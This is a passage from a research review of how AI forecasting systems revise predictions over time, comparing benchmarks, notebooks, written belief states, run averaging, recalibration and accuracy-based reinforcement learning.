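Notes don't prevent large updates when the evidence is strong. Another question was whether a product's Metascore, an average of critics' reviews, would be above 90. When scores above the threshold appeared online the day after release, the models raised their forecasts sharply from one date to the next, while the market stayed below 50%. The Metascore was above 90 when the question resolved. The researchers picked this case because it had the largest update towards the outcome, so it is no more typical than the Norges Bank case.

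In a third case, the forecast jumped for no good reason. Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 American football game between the Eagles and the Titans for news of the upcoming match. The error disappeared on the next date. Between 92% and 95% of the items the models cited had first appeared in the latest search, so the models relied heavily on new results even when they had notes.

### Notebooks for systems that do their own research

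Memory had less consistent effects in Forecast-Dojo. Ye and colleagues tested 12 models on 230 prediction-market events, with four runs on each date. The models searched a news archive, read articles and ran code. In one version they started afresh on every date, while in the other they carried forward a notebook with their probabilities, a dated list of evidence and open questions.

The notebook improved the average Brier score of six models and worsened that of the other six. Some of the improvements had little to do with better judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score of any model, and the notebook improved it from 0.554 to 0.546 on the 0-to-2 scale. But the share of its answers that the software couldn't use also fell, from 4.5% to 0.5%, and the researchers score an unusable answer as an even split between the options. When they compared only the cases where the model gave a usable forecast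 both with and without the notebook, the notebook made its score worse by only 0.001.

The notebook's clearest benefit was lower cost. For the five proprietary models, it cut the price of a forecast by 8% to 33%, with a median of 24%. Most of the savings came after the first date, and they were largest when little new evidence had appeared.

The two benchmarks probably differ because a model without memory loses more in ForecastGym, where it sees only the latest search results and may no longer have last week's evidence. In Forecast-Dojo, it can search the archive again and find the same articles. ForecastGym's results fit this explanation, since rereading everything scored almost the same as keeping notes (0.232 and 0.228), although it required processing twice as much text. A notebook therefore matters most when the system can't recover old evidence another way.

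Ye and colleagues report scores and not the size of updates, so their results can't show whether the notebook also made forecasts steadier.

### Recovering from a bad start

A system that builds on its earlier forecasts also has to abandon them when they are wrong. Goel and colleagues tested this in FutureSim, where agents follow three months of replayed news. The questions are open-ended, such as who will be a country's next prime minister, and an agent can split its probability among up to five answers. The score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for making no forecast and −1 for putting all the probability on wrong answers.

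The researchers gave five agents the same initial forecasts, which came from the weakest agent, Qwen3.6 Plus, and had a negative average score. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved on them by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen hardly improved. None of the agents reached a score of zero by the end of the simulation, although the stronger ones had positive scores when they started from their own forecasts. As questions resolved, the agents also had information showing that their forecasts were scoring badly.

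The agents' instructions could explain at least part of this apparent anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. The agents were told to leave a forecast alone unless they found specific new evidence, so without news a bad forecast would stay in place even if the agent would never have made it. Scores improved quickly on the 46 questions that every agent updated, where the news was probably strong, so the agents could move away from a bad start.

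A second test avoids this problem by using a version of the software without those instructions. GPT-5.5 followed all 330 questions through the simulation, and its final top choice was right on 24.8% of them. When the researchers asked it about each question separately, one day before the answer was due, it was right on 31.2%. It had access to the same news in both cases, so the researchers conclude that it updated inefficiently.

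That is a difference of about 21 questions, and attention could explain some of it. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 had to decide which of hundreds of questions to look at, while in the separate test it gave each one its full attention. The separate forecasts, which GPT-5.5 made afresh, put the right answer first more often. But they didn't distribute the probabilities well, and their Brier-based score was not significantly better.

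Memory still helped in FutureSim. When the researchers stopped three models from writing and reading notes, all three did worse. Models with notes tended to keep a sensible earlier forecast when a search found only weak or old evidence, while models without notes sometimes moved too far towards a plausible alternative. But the researchers also saw agents treat their own earlier reasoning as established fact and become overconfident.

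Small differences between runs can also grow when a system builds on its own work. Three runs of DeepSeek V3.2 drifted further apart over the simulation, although they could all read the same news. When the agents could see the average of one another's forecasts, they moved closer together, even though the scoring rewarded them for being accurate where the others weren't.

### Becoming more confident without news

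A forecast can also change while a model reasons, before any new evidence arrives. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) treated the opinion at the start of a model's answer as its earlier belief and the opinion at the end as its later one. The Martingale Score is the slope from regressing updates on earlier beliefs. The researchers call a positive slope belief entrenchment because it means models tend to become surer of the side they already favoured.

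The researchers used forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions to accept or reject academic papers. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Because the models' own confidence figures can be unreliable, another language model read what they wrote and rated the belief it expressed.

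He et al. found entrenchment across models, subjects and prompts, even when the prompts told the models to think critically. Forecasting was one of the subjects most prone to it, and higher entrenchment scores were associated with less accurate forecasts. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 4, so the size of the effect in late-2026 systems is uncertain.

The direction of the result is fairly convincing, because random errors in rating the first belief would lower the slope, not raise it. A systematic bias in the ratings is harder to rule out. The rating model might overestimate the confidence expressed in a long, one-sided argument relative to the short opinion before it. Several different rating models gave similar results, but they could share this bias.

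A positive slope also doesn't show that the final belief is too strong. If a model's first forecast is 60% when the evidence supports 70%, moving to 70% after reasoning is an improvement. The slope shows that the first forecast was predictably more cautious than the final one. The link with lower accuracy suggests that the extra confidence is often unjustified.

FutureSim supports that interpretation. When Goel and colleagues stopped adding articles, GPT-5.5 grew more confident, which eventually made its average score negative. It was also often confidently wrong in the normal simulation, where 27% of its incorrect final forecasts gave a wrong answer at least a 50% chance.

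### Whether forecasts improve as the event approaches

A system that uses the news well should become more accurate as a question nears its end. Ye and colleagues compared scores from the first and last thirds of each event in Forecast-Dojo.

| Forecaster | Brier score, first third (0 to 2) | Brier score, last third | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models without research | About 0.77 | About 0.77 | Almost none |
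| Models with research, no notebook | 0.670 | 0.606 | 0.064 |
| Models with research and notebook | 0.671 | 0.612 | 0.059 |
| Market | 0.597 | 0.438 | 0.159 |

The models improved about 40% as much as the market did. Their improvement was almost the same with and without a notebook, so it came from reading more recent news and didn't depend on revising an earlier forecast.

The improvement was also concentrated where there was more new evidence. The researchers estimated the amount of new evidence between two dates by counting the items that the other models recorded in their notebooks. For models without a notebook, the score improved by 0.071 per step in the quarter of cases with the most new evidence and by 0.007 in the quarter with the least. Models that recorded more new evidence also improved more over an event, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across the 12 models. The correlation was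 weaker for the number of articles opened (0.49) and the number of searches (0.31). These relationships may not be causal, since a better model could be better at both recording evidence and using it.

The choice of questions may exaggerate the improvement. Ye and colleagues kept only events for which the archive contained enough evidence two days before they ended, and they favoured forecast dates when the market moved. ForecastGym applied no such filter, and the models' scores there stayed roughly flat as events approached. However, its questions lasted two weeks at most, which left less time for useful news to appear.

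In *TIMESEEK*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) found an apparent sharp decline in models' forecasting performance relative to the market. They had 10 models forecast 150 questions from the prediction market Kalshi at five points between opening and closing, with and without web search. They scored each model as 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score), so a positive score means the model beat the market.

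| Model with search | Just after opening | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.132 | −0.401 | −0.955 | −1.018 | −1.334 |

Four of the 10 models beat the market at the start, and all of them were far behind it at the end. Their forecasts could still have improved over that time. If the market's Brier score improved from 0.20 to 0.04, for example, Claude's figures would mean that its own score improved from 0.167 to 0.073. The market would have improved faster, and dividing by its small final score would make the final gap look much larger.

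The models' early wins over the market also call for caution. Lee and colleagues used date filters to keep later information out of the search results, but other tests have shown that such filters leak. A leaked answer would help most while the market was still unsure, and that is when the models did best. Leaks can't explain all of the early wins, because GPT-5.2 also beat the market by 0.125 at the start without search. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so some of the wins may be due to chance.

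TimeSeek also doesn't really test revision, because the models made a new forecast at each point instead of updating an earlier one. Its results measure how well the models used the information available at the time.

### How much of the gap is missed information

Every model in ForecastGym was less accurate than the market. On the last date, the four main models had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with the market's 0.176. The average of their forecasts was still less accurate than the market.

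Tao and colleagues found that the average of the four models' forecasts was spread as widely as the market price and was just as well calibrated, but had only about half the market's discrimination, or ability to tell which events would happen. This suggests that timid forecasts weren't the main cause, because timid forecasts would be closer to 50% than the market's. Larger updates wouldn't improve discrimination unless they were also in the right direction more often.

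The researchers then looked at the 111 cases, from 49 questions, in which models trailed the market by more than 0.1. These cases accounted for more than the whole gap, since the models did slightly better than the market on the rest. Given the outcomes, Gemini 3.8 Flash looked for a fact that would have improved each forecast and checked whether the forecasting model had seen it. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missed public information as to misreading, so misreading can account for at most about a quarter of the gap in these cases.

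One misreading concerned whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. All the models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer could be yes only if exactly 226 passed. Three still put the probability between 43% and 60%, while the market put it at 6%.

More often, the fact was missing from the evidence, usually because a different search service had returned it or because the model that planned the searches didn't include a query for it. In other cases, it was in sales trackers or data dashboards that text searches don't cover.

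This diagnosis is biased towards finding missing facts. A judge that knows the outcome can usually find something that pointed to it, even if nobody could have known beforehand which fact would matter. The finding that models did as well as the market when their evidence pointed the right way is weak for a similar reason. A forecaster who relies on limited evidence will look good or bad depending on whether that evidence happens to be right.

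Comparing search services gives better support for the claim that changing the evidence can matter more than changing the model. Gemini's last-date Brier score ranged from 0.212 to 0.255 depending on the search service, a difference of 0.043, while the best and worst of the four main models differed by only 0.027. Most of the range across search services came from one poor service, Serper.

In TimeSeek, search improved every model's overall score but made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. On political questions, it hurt 7 of the 10 models. GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on these questions without search, scoring −0.005, but its score fell to −0.484 with search. A system can do worse than the market by missing a decisive fact or by updating too far on several unimportant ones.

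### When an earlier forecast should count

The results for memory are easier to reconcile if the earlier forecast is treated as a second opinion. Suppose a system makes a fresh estimate with a random error of standard deviation s, and its earlier forecast had an independent error of the same size. Since then, the justified probability has typically changed by v. The weight on the earlier forecast that gives the smallest expected squared error is

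s² / (2s² + v²).

If forecasts have an error of 6 points, close to the rough estimate for ForecastGym, and the justified probability typically changes by 3 points, the earlier forecast should get a weight of 44%. The system should then move only a little more than halfway to its fresh estimate, and its small steps would be a sign of skill. If a major event has typically changed the justified probability by 30 points, the earlier forecast should get a weight of only 4%. A system that kept using 44% would move about 17 points when it should move about 30.

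So the same habit can be right in a quiet week and wrong after an election. Systems that forecast afresh in effect give the earlier forecast no weight, so their forecasts jump around even when little has happened. Systems with notes are steadier, but they need a way to detect when the old forecast has become useless. A bad starting forecast, like those Goel and colleagues gave their agents, deserves little weight even if nothing has happened since.

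The formula assumes that the two errors are independent. But a model often makes the same mistake twice, as in the Norges Bank case, so asking it again adds little. More reasoning can make the mistake worse.

### Which human habits researchers have tested

Researchers have tested only some of the habits associated with accurate human forecasters, and none of these tests repeats the human analysis.

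| Habit or strength | Closest test in AI systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small updates | Five versions of one model's memory (Tao and colleagues) | Smaller updates mostly went with better scores, but the versions also had different evidence |
| Frequent updates | Agents that chose when to update (Goel and colleagues) | The agent with the fewest updates did poorly, but the agents also differed in ability |
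| Accurate first forecasts | Five agents given the same poor forecasts (Goel and colleagues) | None fully recovered, partly because of their instructions |
| Response to new evidence | Score changes grouped by amount of new evidence (Ye and colleagues) | Larger improvements when more had appeared |

Update frequency is hard to study in AI forecasters because most benchmarks fix the forecast dates. In FutureSim, where agents choose when to update, GPT-5.5 took the most actions and did best, while Qwen3.6 Plus took the fewest and did worst. But DeepSeek V4 Pro updated almost every question and still did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6, which took about as many actions. With only five agents, compared with 515 people in the human study, we can't separate the effect of frequent updating from that of a better model.

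ForecastGym already has the complete forecast streams and outcomes needed for several of the tests used on human forecasters: how often each model repeated its earlier forecast, how much excess volatility its forecasts showed, and whether larger or smaller updates would have improved its last forecast. It reports none of these results. ForecastGym, Forecast-Dojo and FutureSim also don't separate updates due to news from those due only to the passing of time, so they can't show whether systems lower their forecasts correctly as a deadline approaches.

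The five papers also don't compare an AI system's successive forecasts with those of individual superforecasters on the same questions. For comparison, EvolveCast uses a crowd's forecast, ForecastGym, Forecast-Dojo and TimeSeek use market prices, and FutureSim uses outcomes and a few market prices. Gemini's average update of 4.5 points in ForecastGym is well below the superforecasters' 11 points, but the schedules and questions differed too much for this to show that Gemini updates more carefully or more timidly than they do.

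## Improving updating without retraining the model

Most people who build forecasting systems can't retrain the underlying model, but they can change its instructions, the notes it keeps, how many times they run it and how they correct its final forecast. Changing the instructions is easiest but has helped least. The other methods have made some systems more accurate, but researchers have rarely checked whether those methods improve updating.

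### Instructions

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, 2025) compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 ForecastBench questions with each prompt. A second study tested 18 longer prompts on six models. One prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster, asked it to start from base rates and adjust for recent news, and warned about "the risks of over-adjusting and excessive volatility".

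The table shows how some of the prompts changed the Brier score, which averaged about 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. A positive change means the prompt made forecasts less accurate.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask how often the event would occur in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | No |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 | No |
| Superforecaster persona with the warning | −0.002 | No |
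| Superforecaster persona in one sentence | −0.001 | No |
| Estimate the odds under several conditions | +0.023 | Yes |
| Start with a prior and apply Bayes' rule to each piece of information | +0.030 | Yes |
| Propose five answers, then choose the best | +0.033 | Yes |

No prompt in either study improved accuracy in the main analysis, though a simpler analysis found small but statistically significant gains for the first two prompts.

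The Bayesian prompt produced bolder forecasts, averaging 20 points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also produced bolder forecasts (17 points) but didn't make them less accurate, so boldness alone doesn't explain why the Bayesian prompt hurt accuracy. A likelier cause is that the models had no news to update on. Each "new" piece of information came from the model's own memory, so the prior may already have reflected it, in which case the model counted it twice.

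The odds prompt has a different flaw. The model has to list two or three statements that would make the event more or less likely if true, and give new odds in each case, but it doesn't have to give the odds if the statements are false. Bayes' rule requires both sets of odds, weighted by their probabilities. If a model mostly thinks of developments that would make the event more likely, its final forecast will be too high. Consistent with this, the average forecast under this prompt was 50%, while each model's average across all prompts was between 42% and 45%.

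Newer tests have also found little benefit from changing the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies prompts and keeps the best, but the resulting prompts barely affected performance. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tried two alternative prompts, one asking for a structured reference class and the other for a mixture of scenarios, on models including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. Neither prompt systematically improved accuracy, although predicting the results of economics experiments is a different task from following the news.

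Builders of successful bots report similar experiences. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 prize winners from a recent bot tournament for *Programming Prescience*, and several had dropped elaborate techniques that didn't help. One top-five builder gives explicit advice on updating. His bot starts from a human crowd forecast when it can find one, judges how strong that forecast is, and adjusts strong ones less in response to news. Another builder has the same model instance defend its forecast against a new critic each round, so that the forecaster doesn't keep changing its approach. Both ideas are sensible, but the interviews don't show whether either makes updates more accurate.

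All the prompt experiments above measured the accuracy of single forecasts, so they can't show whether a warning about volatility makes a system's forecasts steadier from week to week. He and colleagues measured updating, but only within a single answer, and found entrenchment with every system prompt they tried.

### A written belief state

Another option is to make the model keep a running record of its belief. Kevin Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), the subject of *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, does this while researching a single forecast. Its belief state contains a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against with sources, and questions still to investigate. BLF works in a loop:

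1. The model reads the question, the market price if there is one, and the history of its research so far.
2. It writes a new belief state, explains why its probability changed, and chooses an action, such as a web search.
3. The software carries out the action, filters out web results that contain later information, and adds the belief state and the results to the history.
4. The loop repeats for up to ten steps, or until the model submits a forecast.

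Despite the system's name, the model doesn't calculate its new probability with Bayes' rule. It reads the evidence and writes down a number.

In one run, the model forecast whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. It started at 50% and fell to 5% after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% after learning that President Trump had signed an executive order and that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed there for seven more steps, then submitted a forecast of 28%, reasoning that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images that can take years to update. The question resolved no.

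These updates are very large. Going from 5% to 65% requires a likelihood ratio of about 35. The final drop didn't follow a new search result. The model had already seen signs that the maps were fixed images but hadn't taken them into account until then. Including the jump to the outcome, the stream's movement was 0.78, compared with an average of 0.25 for a Bayesian who starts at 50%. That much movement in a single stream isn't extreme enough to prove an error, but the example shows that a written belief state doesn't guarantee small or timely updates.

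Murphy tested BLF with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 ForecastBench questions, half market questions and half dataset questions. He reports a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score)), which gives 50 for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect forecasts. BLF scored 73.3 and an earlier Cassi system scored 70.8. A baseline that copied market prices for the market questions and used historical base rates for the dataset questions scored 69.9. Of the four AI systems compared, only BLF beat this baseline by a statistically significant margin.

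The comparison with other systems may be biased in BLF's favour. The other systems submitted their forecasts in October and November 2025, while BLF forecast the same questions later using date-filtered searches. For the first of the two dates, an audit flagged possible leaks of later information in only 1.5% of the search results BLF saw, but these were spread over 14 of the 76 questions on which it had searched the web.

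A fairer test of the belief state removes it but keeps the same searches and tools. The results for both versions are averages of five runs.

| Model | Brier Index without belief state | Change with it | Change on market questions | Change on dataset questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +3.0 | +5.3 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +2.0 | +4.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

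Removing the belief state clearly hurt both Gemini models and, if anything, slightly helped GPT-5.4. Notebooks carried from one date to the next also had mixed effects in Forecast-Dojo, so builders should test a belief state on the model they plan to use.

On market questions, copying the market price scored 81.5. All three models did worse than that without a belief state, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2 with one. The belief state also cut the average standard deviation across Gemini's runs on these questions from 9.4 points to 3.0. This can explain only a small part of the gain, because averaging five runs already removes most of the noise. Noise of 9.4 points adds about 0.094² / 5, or 0.002, to the Brier score of the average, while the belief state improved that score by about 0.020. The belief state may have mainly stopped the model from moving its forecasts too far from the price for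 poor reasons. The version without a belief state also lacked an explicit instruction to start from a base rate, which could account for some of the difference.

A belief state may also make it possible to discard old search results. In a separate test, Murphy kept only the original question, the latest belief state and the newest result at each step. This version scored 75.1 on 92 questions, compared with 72.7 when the model kept its whole history, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

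All of these results concern final accuracy. BLF records a probability at every step, so researchers could use the same runs to test whether its updates are predictable or too volatile. That would test updating during one research session, but not from week to week as news arrives.

### Calculating the update with a formula

Murphy also tested a version in which the model judges the evidence and a formula calculates the new probability. After each search, Gemini 3 Flash rates from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the answer were yes, and separately how typical they would be if it were no. If the two scores are y and n, the update is

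new log-odds = old log-odds + α × ln((y + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

The added 0.5 prevents a score of zero from producing an infinite update. The factor α, called tempering, is 1 in Bayes' rule. But search results often overlap, so treating each one as independent counts the same evidence more than once. A smaller α compensates by shrinking every update. In the most accurate version of the formula, α was 0.35.

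Suppose the forecast is 20%, and a search result scores 8 if the answer is yes and 3 if it is no. The estimated likelihood ratio is 8.5 / 3.5, or 2.43. Without tempering, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.61, and the forecast rises to 38%. With tempering, the ratio becomes 2.43^0.35, or 1.36, and the forecast rises only to 25%.

| Evidence, starting from 20% | Forecast without tempering | Forecast with α = 0.35 |
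|---|---|---|
| One result scoring 8 and 3 | 38% | 25% |
| Five results, each scoring 8 and 3 | 95% | 54% |
| One result scoring 10 and 0 | 84% | 42% |

If the scores are accurate and the five results in the second row are independent, 95% is correct and tempering leaves the forecast far too low. If the results all repeat one story, 38% is correct and even the tempered forecast is too high. A fixed factor can't account for this difference because it shrinks every update, whether or not the evidence is weak.

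Tempering also limits the response to decisive news. The largest ratio the scores can produce is 10.5 / 0.5, or 21, which tempering reduces to 2.9. Even an official announcement that settled the question would raise a 20% forecast only to 42%.

Murphy replayed the same evidence from 80 questions to both versions. The ordinary belief state scored 70.4 on the Brier Index, the best formula 65.7, and the starting forecast with no updates 63.1. In Brier scores, the formula improved on the starting forecast by about two-fifths as much as the ordinary belief state did. This overstates the formula's performance, because Murphy chose α using the same 80 questions.

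Poor estimates of the evidence's strength seem to cause much of the problem. When the model rated raw search text without a summary of earlier evidence, the best α was only 0.05, so the formula worked best when it almost ignored the ratings. Condensing the text and showing the model earlier evidence helped, but typicality scores are still a rough substitute for likelihoods. Asking directly for the likelihood ratio was worse, and the answers often pointed in the wrong direction. The formula also cannot reconsider old evidence, which the model did in its last step on the WorldAtlas question. Murphy's main system uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, so using Flash to rate the evidence may explain some of the gap.

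This experiment comes closer to testing updating than the others, because it changes the update rule and keeps the evidence fixed. But Murphy scored only the final forecasts, so the results don't show which updates were too large or too small.

### Combining runs

Averaging several runs is a more reliable way to improve a system. Alur and colleagues ran their system, AIA Forecaster, ten times on each question in a ForecastBench set and compared several ways of combining the results.

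| Method | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| One run chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| A model chooses the best of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| A supervisor model searches for facts to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

On a larger set of market questions, most of the benefit came from the first five runs. Models that only read the ten forecasts did worse than a simple average because they gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. The supervisor did better because it could look up the disputed facts, and its forecast replaced the average only when the supervisor was highly confident in the change. This method may not work for every system, since Murphy found in preliminary tests that a similar one did worse than simple averaging.

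Averaging helps updating mainly by reducing the changes caused by noise. If each run has an independent error of 5 points, averaging ten runs on each date cuts the noise in the change between two dates from 7.1 points to 2.2. The average should then hardly move in a week without news, and a 5-point change is more likely to reflect new information.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share. If the shared error has variance u² and each run's own error has variance s², the average of n runs has an error variance of u² + s²/n. More runs shrink only the second part. If every run gives weak evidence too much weight, the average will move too far. The runs' close agreement would then make a bad update look reliable.

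In the WorldAtlas question, for example, only one of the five runs took the fixed map images into account, and it ended at 28%. The other four missed this, so the average was 57%. A supervisor might have noticed the disagreement and checked how the site updates its maps, but not if all five runs had missed the same point.

Alur and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the combined forecasts. The reduction in noise between dates follows from the arithmetic if the errors are independent, but they didn't test it on a forecast stream.

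### Recalibrating the final number

Platt scaling can correct language models' tendency to hedge. It replaces a forecast's log-odds with a × log-odds + b. Alur and colleagues set b to zero and a to √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work, which pushes every forecast away from 50%. This improved the Brier score of their averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had given. They warn that it also pushes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% further from the truth.

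The benefit depends on how much the system hedges. Murphy found no clear overall improvement from recalibrating BLF with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human forecasts may need the same correction, since the best value of *a* for the superforecasters' forecasts in Alur and colleagues' comparison was 1.72.

Recalibration also changes the size of every later update. It multiplies the log-odds difference between two forecasts by a, so with a = 1.73, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves the forecast as if the ratio were 2.0. The effect in percentage points depends on where the forecast starts.

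| Original update | After recalibration | Original size | New size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 50% to 59% | 5 points | 9 points |
| 60% to 70% | 67% to 81% | 10 points | 14 points |
| 90% to 95% | 98% to 99% | 5 points | 2 points |

Recalibration makes small updates larger in percentage points between about 24% and 76%, and smaller outside that range. The larger updates are right if the original system understated its log-odds by the same factor on every date. If it understated them only in its early forecasts, recalibration will make its later updates too large. A builder can check for this by fitting *a* separately to early and late forecasts.

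Recalibration also amplifies noise. Near 50%, using a = √3 multiplies the noise's standard deviation by 1.73 and triples its contribution to excess volatility. Averaging three independent runs before recalibrating would cancel this increase. Alur and colleagues measured the effect of recalibration only on final accuracy, and forecasts could fluctuate much more over time even if the Brier score on one date improved.

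If the system has access to its previous forecasts, the builder should store the original numbers and recalibrate only the copy that users see. Otherwise the correction compounds. Suppose recalibration turns a 60% forecast into 67%, and the 67% goes into the model's notes for the next week. If there is no news and the model repeats that number, recalibration will turn it into 77%, and a week later into 89%.

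## Training models to update better

Retraining can change how a model turns evidence into a probability, while instructions and notes mostly don't. Rewarding the accuracy of its forecast on every date already favours small updates when the news is weak and large ones when it is strong. Adding a bonus for small steps, to imitate superforecasters' habits, would make forecasts worse.

### Rewarding accuracy on every date

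In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn high rewards more likely. For forecasting, the reward can be the negative of the Brier score, calculated after the question resolves. Like a person scored this way, the model earns the most on average by reporting the probability that the evidence supports. If each date's forecast is rewarded separately, this is true on every date, whatever the model reported before. For example, if the evidence supports 30% on Monday, 33% on Tuesday and 80% on Wednesday, those are the best reports for the three days.

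*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to models that do their own research. It shows that a model's expected shortfall against an ideal forecaster is the sum of an information gap, the loss from missing available evidence, and a reporting gap, the loss from misjudging the evidence it found. Suppose the evidence a model found supports 60%, because the full archive would support 80% in half of such cases and 40% in the other half. If the model reports 50%, its reporting gap is 0.1², or 0.01, and its information gap is 0.2², or 0.04. Maximising the reward minimises the total, and making the forecasts smoother doesn't reduce it.

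### What a penalty on large updates would do

Suppose a developer also subtracts w times the squared change from the previous forecast, q. Leaving out a term that the model can't affect, the best report r now minimises

(r − p)² + w(r − q)²,

which gives

r = (p + wq) / (1 + w).

With w = 0.5, a model at 30% that should move to 80% moves only to (0.8 + 0.15) / 1.5, or about 63%. The table shows its forecasts over the next two dates, when there is no news, assuming it maximises its reward one date at a time.

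| Date | Probability the evidence supports | Best report with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2, after major news | 80% | 63% |
| 3, no news | 80% | 74% |
| 4, no news | 80% | 78% |

The honest stream has two different forecasts and one 50-point update. The penalised stream has four different forecasts and an average update of 16 points, so its habits look much more like a superforecaster's. But it is less accurate on every date after the news, and its next two updates are predictable, which violates the martingale property.

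Giving some weight to an earlier forecast helps when new estimates are noisy. But the penalty fixes that weight at a third, the same after an election result as in a quiet week. The Brier reward already discourages noise, because noise worsens the average score, while a bonus for frequent updates would encourage it.

Evidence from human forecasters supports the same conclusion. The best forecasters made small updates largely because their first forecasts were good, and shrinking people's updates made their last forecasts less accurate. A developer who wants a model to make small updates should therefore reward accuracy from the first forecast onward.

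### Reinforcement learning on outcomes

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and news headlines. Its accuracy matched or beat that of leading models at the time.

The forecasting company Mantic applied the approach to a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and described the work in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026). Mantic trained the model on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date, with the Brier score as the reward. On unseen questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's. This score is logarithmic, with 0 for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect forecasts, so the typical probability the model gave to what actually happened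 rose from about 65% to 69%.

Mantic ran the research for each question once, before training, and stored the results in a fixed prompt. The model never saw the same question on a later date, so the training didn't teach it to revise a forecast, and the test didn't measure whether it could.

One feature of Mantic's system could still help with updating. The model describes when an event might happen as a weighted mixture of scenarios, and software uses this to calculate the probability that it happens by the deadline. The same description determines how much the forecast should fall as time passes without the event. Suppose it gives a 10% chance of a coup within 30 days and 28% within 90. If there is no coup in the first 30 days, the forecast for the original 90-day deadline should be (28 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 20%. Software could make this update without running the model again.

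Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet to forecast each question on several dates. They started with GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, and used 1,028 resolved Polymarket events, which gave 3,965 event-date pairs. On each date the model searched a news archive, read articles and submitted probabilities, and its reward was the negative of its Brier score. They tested AlphaBet on Forecast-Dojo's 230 later events and on questions from FutureX, another forecasting benchmark. Scores are on the 0-to-2 scale.

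| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates, no notebook | 0.626 | 0.528 |
| Trained on several dates, with notebook | 0.630 | 0.545 |

For comparison, the market scored 0.498 on the Forecast-Dojo events. The advantage of training on several dates was largest early on, at 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the end and 0.017 for those made in the last three days. If better early forecasts leave less to correct later, this training should make updates smaller without rewarding small updates directly, but Ye and colleagues report only accuracy, not the size of updates. The version trained on several dates also saw nearly four times as many different forecasting tasks, which confounds the comparison. Training on one date from each of 3,965 events might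 have worked as well.

The notebook didn't help. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because each forecast's reward depends only on that date's score, so the model gets no reward for writing a note that improves next week's forecast. The most accurate version therefore starts afresh on every date, so it learned to forecast well from the evidence available at the time but not to carry a belief forward.

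To find out what the training had improved, the researchers saved the articles that the untrained model and the trained model had each found. They then had both models forecast from each set without doing more research.

| Forecaster | No articles | Articles the untrained model found | Articles the trained model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained model | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

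Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and better forecasting from the same articles improved it by about 0.06. More than half of that second gain was present even when the models saw no articles, so that part reflects more sensible default probabilities. But the trained model also gained more from reading. The untrained model's articles improved the trained model's score by 0.123 and the untrained model's score by 0.099. Among the results on training with real news, this comparison comes closest to measuring better updating.

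### A detail of the training method that causes overconfidence

Both projects used versions of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several forecasts for the same question and training reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. The standard version also divides each forecast's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Mantic left this step out, as did Ye and colleagues, who show why it matters.

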